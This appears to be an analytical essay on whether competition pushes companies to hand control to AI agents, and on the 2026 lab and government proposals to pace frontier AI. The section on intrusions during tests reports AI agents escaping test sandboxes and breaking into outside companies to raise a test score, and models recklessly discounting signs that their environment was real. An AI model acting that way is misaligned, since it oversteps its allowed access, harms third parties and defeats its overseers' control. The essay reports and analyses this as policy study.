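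Insurers worry most about many losses happening at once. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by an AI supplier's error. Such an error is possible when many companies build agents on the same model.

An insurance exclusion leaves a company to pay for any damage it causes, which should encourage caution, as liability did in the example of the two firms. But it does little to restrain a company that could not pay, and it makes compulsory insurance for such companies harder to introduce. Some insurers instead cover the risk and charge for it. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover through a start-up called Armilla. The policy pays out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, which gives the insurer a reason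 to examine the tool before anyone relies on it.

### More code, but few more releases

Programmers have adopted agents faster than almost any other profession, so they provide an early test of how much an organisation gains. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the results that September in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

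This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and test it. But the same result could also increase the pressure to remove people. Suppose a release takes ten working days, including 3.6 days of writing code. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, the release takes about 7.7 days, and the team can publish 30% more releases. Suppose also that human review takes two days either way. Skipping it would have let the team publish 25% more releases before AI, but would let them publish 35% more with AI.

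These figures are only illustrative, and coding activity is not the same as coding speed. Still, they show that a slow human step can delay the effects of AI even as the team gives up more by keeping that step. If customers care little about how often new versions appear, the team has no reason to skip the review. The finding about downloads suggests that many customers do not care much.

### Unreliable agents and unwanted ones

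Most companies without AI are not resisting pressure to use it. Those that see no use for an agent have not yet had to choose between adopting one quickly and keeping control of it. In the 2025 British survey, 80% of businesses neither used AI nor planned to, and 51% considered it irrelevant to their work. The Technopolis Group, which helped conduct the research, lists the lack of an identified need and of skills as the main barriers.

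Other companies hold back because agents fail too often, but this reason is quickly becoming weaker. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. It measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

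The effect on a company's decision can be sudden. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an agent costs $20 to run, and checking its work takes $100 of a manager's time. If the agent fails, the company hires the freelancer.

| Approach | Expected cost per project |
|---|---|
| Freelancer only | $600 |
| Agent first, 2.5% success | $705 |
| Agent first, 41.3% success | $472 |
| Agent first, 41.3% success, but checking costs $250 | $622 |

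With these invented prices, the agent becomes worth trying once it succeeds more than 20% of the time, so a company could have had good reason to refuse agents in 2025 and adopt them a year later. In the last row, the agent saves money only if the manager checks its work less thoroughly. A company might reduce checking even without a rival, but it would find this harder to resist if a competitor were already charging less.

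Some companies have reasons to keep control over AI agents that better performance would not remove. American lenders must tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision, however accurate their software is. The Chinese state-owned enterprises that banned OpenClaw were protecting their data, and a more capable agent could expose just as much of it. A company that fears an uninsured loss may keep its limits on agents even if accidents become rare, because one large accident could still ruin it.

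Outsiders can't easily tell which reason a company has for limiting its agents. The developers in Pan and colleagues' study named reliability as their main problem, which suggests that many of today's limits are temporary. As those limits are lifted, companies may replace frequent approvals with monitoring and narrow permissions, as Narayanan and Kapoor hope, or they may drop the approvals without adding other safeguards.

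### How much do executives fear their rivals?

The most direct evidence of competitive pressure comes from companies that sell AI. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, published in May 2025, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. Executives rarely admit this, so the answer deserves some weight. But the question was about investment in technology generally, and a company can spend heavily on AI without giving an agent any more access. IBM also benefits when executives believe their competitors are hurrying to invest.

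Stephen Messer (2026), the cofounder of an AI company, wrote in Fortune that 76% of executives think their companies are leaders in AI but only 10% are. If the first figure is right, most executives do not think they are behind, although they may still worry about being overtaken. Messer's business, like IBM's, gains from persuading companies that they need to do more.

Consultants and governments encourage the same worry. The consulting firm BCG (2026) tells British companies not to wait, because they risk "falling further behind the frontier". The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* warns that slow adopters may lose ground to "faster-moving overseas competitors". These warnings are attempts to create pressure and do not show how strongly companies feel it.

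Companies seem to have adopted AI at about the pace they expected. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' plans with their later behaviour. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by the second quarter of 2026 about 21% were. If rivals had pushed many firms to rush, use would probably have exceeded those plans by more. The comparison can't rule out pressure from rivals, since firms may have allowed for it when they planned, and it doesn't measure whether they skipped any checks.

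### Replies to the case for restraint

Even if AI's effects start slowly, they may not stay slow. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply published on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It also argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks, which is an argument for racing.

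Averages across all businesses also obscure the companies that matter most to the competition argument. Critch's production web needs only the most automated firms, so a bakery that ignores AI does not slow it. Frontier labs could move even faster, because they can use their own agents to develop the next model without waiting for customers to adopt them. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that if AI could rapidly improve itself, the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage. Slow adoption elsewhere would then offer little protection.

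Commercial pressure to be cautious also depends on companies' mistakes being survivable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page accompanying their book on the subject, they reply that even the more careful AI companies are reckless, and that no company could build such a system safely with anything like present methods. If they are right, no market would be left to punish a company after the first serious failure. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for a less extreme case, in which a company controls so many devices that its collapse would come too late to help anyone. Neither argument applies to a hospital or shop with a badly designed agent, because the agent's failures are limited and customers can leave.

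In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, and said the speed of adoption was worth watching. Software development is now close to an exception, since Claude Code no longer asks for approval by default. That change gives some support to both views. Business customers who stopped approving each step produced more code, but Anthropic replaced their approval with a more effective check.

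### Observations that would decide between the two views

Both sides can explain why companies restrict unreliable agents, so the useful evidence will come from agents that seldom fail.

| Situation | If AI is a normal technology | If competition forces handovers |
|---|---|---|
| An agent becomes reliable | Companies drop step-by-step approval but keep monitoring, narrow permissions and ways to undo its actions | Companies drop these limits too |
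| A rival gives its agents more access | Other companies follow only after their own tests | Other companies follow within weeks and shorten their tests |
| An agent causes a serious accident | Customers leave and competitors tighten their limits | Customers stay with the faster or cheaper product |
| A company wants to withdraw an agent | It does so quickly and keeps its place in the market | It finds that it no longer has the staff, or loses business to rivals |

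Researchers cannot settle most of these points with existing surveys, which cover whether a company uses AI but seldom what its AI systems are allowed to do. In a better survey, they would ask whether an agent can spend money, change customer records or run programs without human approval, and when the company last changed those permissions. They would also have to repeat the survey with the same companies every few months to compare permissions before and after a competitor's launch.

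## The 2026 attempt to slow down together

If companies drop their checks mainly because they fear their rivals, they should welcome a rule that binds them all. In the second half of 2026, leaders of several frontier labs said they wanted something like this. Staff from competing companies signed a joint letter, and six companies signed an accord at the White House. But by early December, no American law limited how fast they could develop AI.

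### AI that works on its successors

The companies were alarmed partly by how much of their own research AI had begun to do. A lab whose models help to build better models could speed up with each generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. This would also hand AI systems more of the decisions that shape future systems and leave people less time to examine each one.

The evidence that this had begun was mixed. In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the lab saw no significant speed-up in its progress, and that its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Programmers elsewhere wrote much more code with AI but released only somewhat more software.

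Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on November 29. AI may have helped with experiments and ideas in ways that a count of code changes misses, but he gave no figure to compare with October's. On November 10, the AI Futures Project, which had supplied the starting figures for Gan's model, moved its forecasts much earlier, citing as its main evidence an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

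### Intrusions during tests

The other cause of alarm was a series of break-ins by AI models during cybersecurity tests. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They were trying to get a higher score on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

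Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

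Nobody had decided to give the models this access. The models used methods the companies had not authorised, but they were working on tasks the companies had set, so these were not clear cases of a rogue system with its own goals. They did show that a lab can be wrong about what its models can access.

It is less clear that rivalry was to blame. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. Competition may have rushed them, but managers also ignore warnings without that pressure.

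### From a letter to a draft law

The calls for a slowdown became more specific over the following four months.

| 2026 | Proposal or agreement | What it asks, and of whom | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Employees' letter | The US government should help build tools for slowing AI development | Nothing |
| September | Amodei's first essay | Companies should admit outside evaluators, and governments should help set the pace | Nothing, though Anthropic committed itself to admitting evaluators |
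| September | Senate draft | AI companies should take reasonable care, and the government could block unsafe models | Federal law, if Congress passes it |
| September 29 | White House accord | Six companies should set up four layers of controls and audits | The companies' own word |
| November 30 | Amodei's second essay | Congress should require audits and limit the speed of development | Federal law, if Congress passes it |

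*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 people working at AI companies, including senior executives, had signed the July letter by the day after its publication. They wanted the government to help prepare the means for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed this aim in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying it expected that AI might one day speed up frontier development so much that the world would have to set a slower pace.

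Supporting the letter required very little of a company, since no one had to hold back a model. The tools could still matter a great deal, because a common rule does little good if companies cannot check that their rivals are following it. Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments that wait for an emergency will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and called for an immediate slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. This is close to the "pacing" in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms advance no faster than safety does. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call.

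Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outsiders, called "embedded evaluators", much the same access as employees. Democratic governments would work with the industry to control the pace of AI. The United States would also try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on exports to China. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested a similar role for outside evaluators, so that firms could not hide unreleased models from their rivals.

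Government vetting had so far given the public little reassurance of that kind. In August the White House and several companies reviewed a framework for examining frontier models before release. The White House planned to keep the details secret, and participation was voluntary, Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

The Senate draft came closer to a common rule, at least for companies under American law. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, so its net effect would depend on whether the federal rules were stronger than the ones they replaced.

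### The accord's four layers

On September 29, six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the president's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers that companies should establish.

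1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. **An internal check.** A team inside the company confirms that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An outside check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
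4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three groups and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This structure would help find controls that exist on paper but do not work. For example, a competent inspection of either kind could have found Knight Capital's disconnected trading limit. An independent committee also gives auditors someone to report to besides the managers who want to release the model.

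The accord is much weaker as a common rule. Each company can meet its terms with different controls, and the accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects no slowdown from it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

People at the White House disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is compatible with both views. The accord makes regulation less necessary if Sacks is right, but it could become the first draft of a law if Amodei is.

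### A speed limit of fourteen days

On November 30, Amodei (2026) published a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. The law would let the government block risky training. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

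Anthropic also voluntarily adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. During that time, it can still use the new model for other work and continue capability research with its staff and older models.

The time lost is therefore less than 14 days. Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did. In 14 days without it, researchers would do about 9 days' worth of the work they could do with it, so they would lose about 5 days. In a 90-day wait, they would lose 30. If each new model brought a larger improvement, the same wait would slow the company down more, which makes sense for a rule meant to prevent runaway self-improvement.

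Olle Häggström, a critic of the AI race, considers the offer absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. He compares the labs to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but offers to drive slightly slower.

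The disagreement is partly about what extra time would achieve. Amodei believes that careful training, testing and oversight can make the risks very small, so a few more weeks with each model could prevent mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. If nobody knows how to make a far more capable system safe, a short wait would only postpone the problem. Amodei rejects a longer pause as infeasible and undesirable, because of AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first.

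Amodei also argues that one company's safety practices can spread to others without a law. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and it is most plausible for practices that are easy to adopt, such as letting in evaluators. Losing a few recruits seems unlikely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress. Amodei also concedes that a company's example has more influence when the company is in the lead, although staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

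### Replies from Washington and Beijing

On the day of the accord, the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

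Trump's main objection was the risk of losing ground to China. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. By December, Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

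The president's fear is reasonable if a rule binds only American companies and their lead is small. A wait that set a company back 30 days per model would use up a six-month lead in six generations if Chinese developers did not slow down too. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He wants to keep export controls on China, which could lengthen the American lead and so make a slowdown less risky.

But the same controls make an agreement harder to reach. Chinese critics have called the American proposals a Cold War tactic, and they have some grounds for saying so, because under Amodei's plan, China would cooperate on safety while the United States kept restricting what China can buy. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a request to accept second place. China might still gain from a slowdown if the danger is great enough, since a catastrophe would harm it too, but it would have less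 reason to trust the United States.

The two governments did take one small step. Around Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either side builds. Soon afterward, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Without some arrangement between the two countries, a common rule for American companies would not remove the strongest argument for racing.

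### Would the companies gain from a rule?

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than start-ups can, so expensive rules may protect them from new competitors. Anthropic had also written its own bill. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Politico obtained the confidential draft, which would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

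That threshold does suit developers, since few models would ever reach it. It is close to the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use to separate a containable deviation from a more serious loss of control. A gradual handover spread over thousands of employers would probably not count, because no single model would threaten that much damage.

Sacks's charge fits the proposed speed limit less well. Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model they had just built, which would slow the leaders most and help others catch up. A rule that serves its supporters' interests can still be good. As Bueno de Mesquita pointed out, companies caught in a dangerous race have selfish reasons to want regulation, even if the rest of society benefits too. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers and not letting companies choose their own evaluators.

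Others doubt that the companies are sincere, because the companies keep releasing new models and products. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented a range of products that work more independently, including a personal assistant. Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, about eight weeks after Amodei had called for a slowdown.

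These releases are weak evidence of bad faith, because in a collective-action problem a sincere company and an insincere one would both keep releasing until a rule existed. They would differ over measures that put them at little disadvantage whatever rivals do, such as working with embedded evaluators, and over how they lobbied once Congress had a serious bill. A company that blamed competition but refused to work with embedded evaluators would be harder to believe. Anthropic has begun working with them, which is some evidence in its favour.

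### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics say the race exists partly because people keep describing it as one. That can be true only if a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In the example of human approval, a firm gained by dropping the check whatever it expected its rival to do, so changing its expectations would not change its choice.

Expectations matter much more in the earlier AGI example, where winning was worth −10, losing −40, both racing −25 on average and both holding back 0. If the rival goes ahead with probability *p*, waiting is worth −40*p* and racing is worth −10(1 − *p*) − 25*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 40%.

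A leader who put that probability at 30% would wait, since −12 is better than −14.5. One who put it at 50% would race, since −17.5 is better than −20. A few alarming speeches could move a leader from 30% to 50%, and the decision to race would then confirm the rival's fears. Public statements in favour of slowing down could have the opposite effect if rivals believed them.

People have made such mistakes before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead, and the warnings helped justify building more missiles. Travis Kalanick's fear that Uber could not survive falling behind in self-driving cars also proved wrong.

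But talk cannot explain all of the pressure. Companies do lose customers to better models, they have to recover what they spend on computing, and a rival's progress can be real. Talk is a more convincing explanation for governments, which often have to guess at each other's secret programmes, than for companies, which can try a competitor's product the day it appears. Those who call for restraint sometimes add to the pressure too. Amodei's second essay asks the industry to slow down but also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

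### What the companies delayed

The clearest delay was at Anthropic, which put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports both this delay and the 14-day wait. The delay is a bigger sacrifice than the wait, although Anthropic could recover some of the time by training faster later or by using the interval to improve its methods.

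OpenAI paused training in response to its agents' break-ins, before any of the joint proposals. In September Altman also said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports. The delay could ease pressure from shareholders, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

No lab is known to have postponed the release of a finished model because of the letter, the accord or Amodei's proposals, and none is known to have permanently withdrawn access from agents that customers were already using. Agents' access mostly widened during these months. In August, Anthropic began making automated checks the default in Claude Code, replacing user approval, and OpenAI's September products let agents do more on their own.

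Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of its announcement, according to Parekh. One morning's price is weak evidence, and the delay was only six weeks, but the rise does not suggest that shareholders would have forced the company to abandon the delay. Its competitors have made no matching commitment, so they could use that time to catch up.
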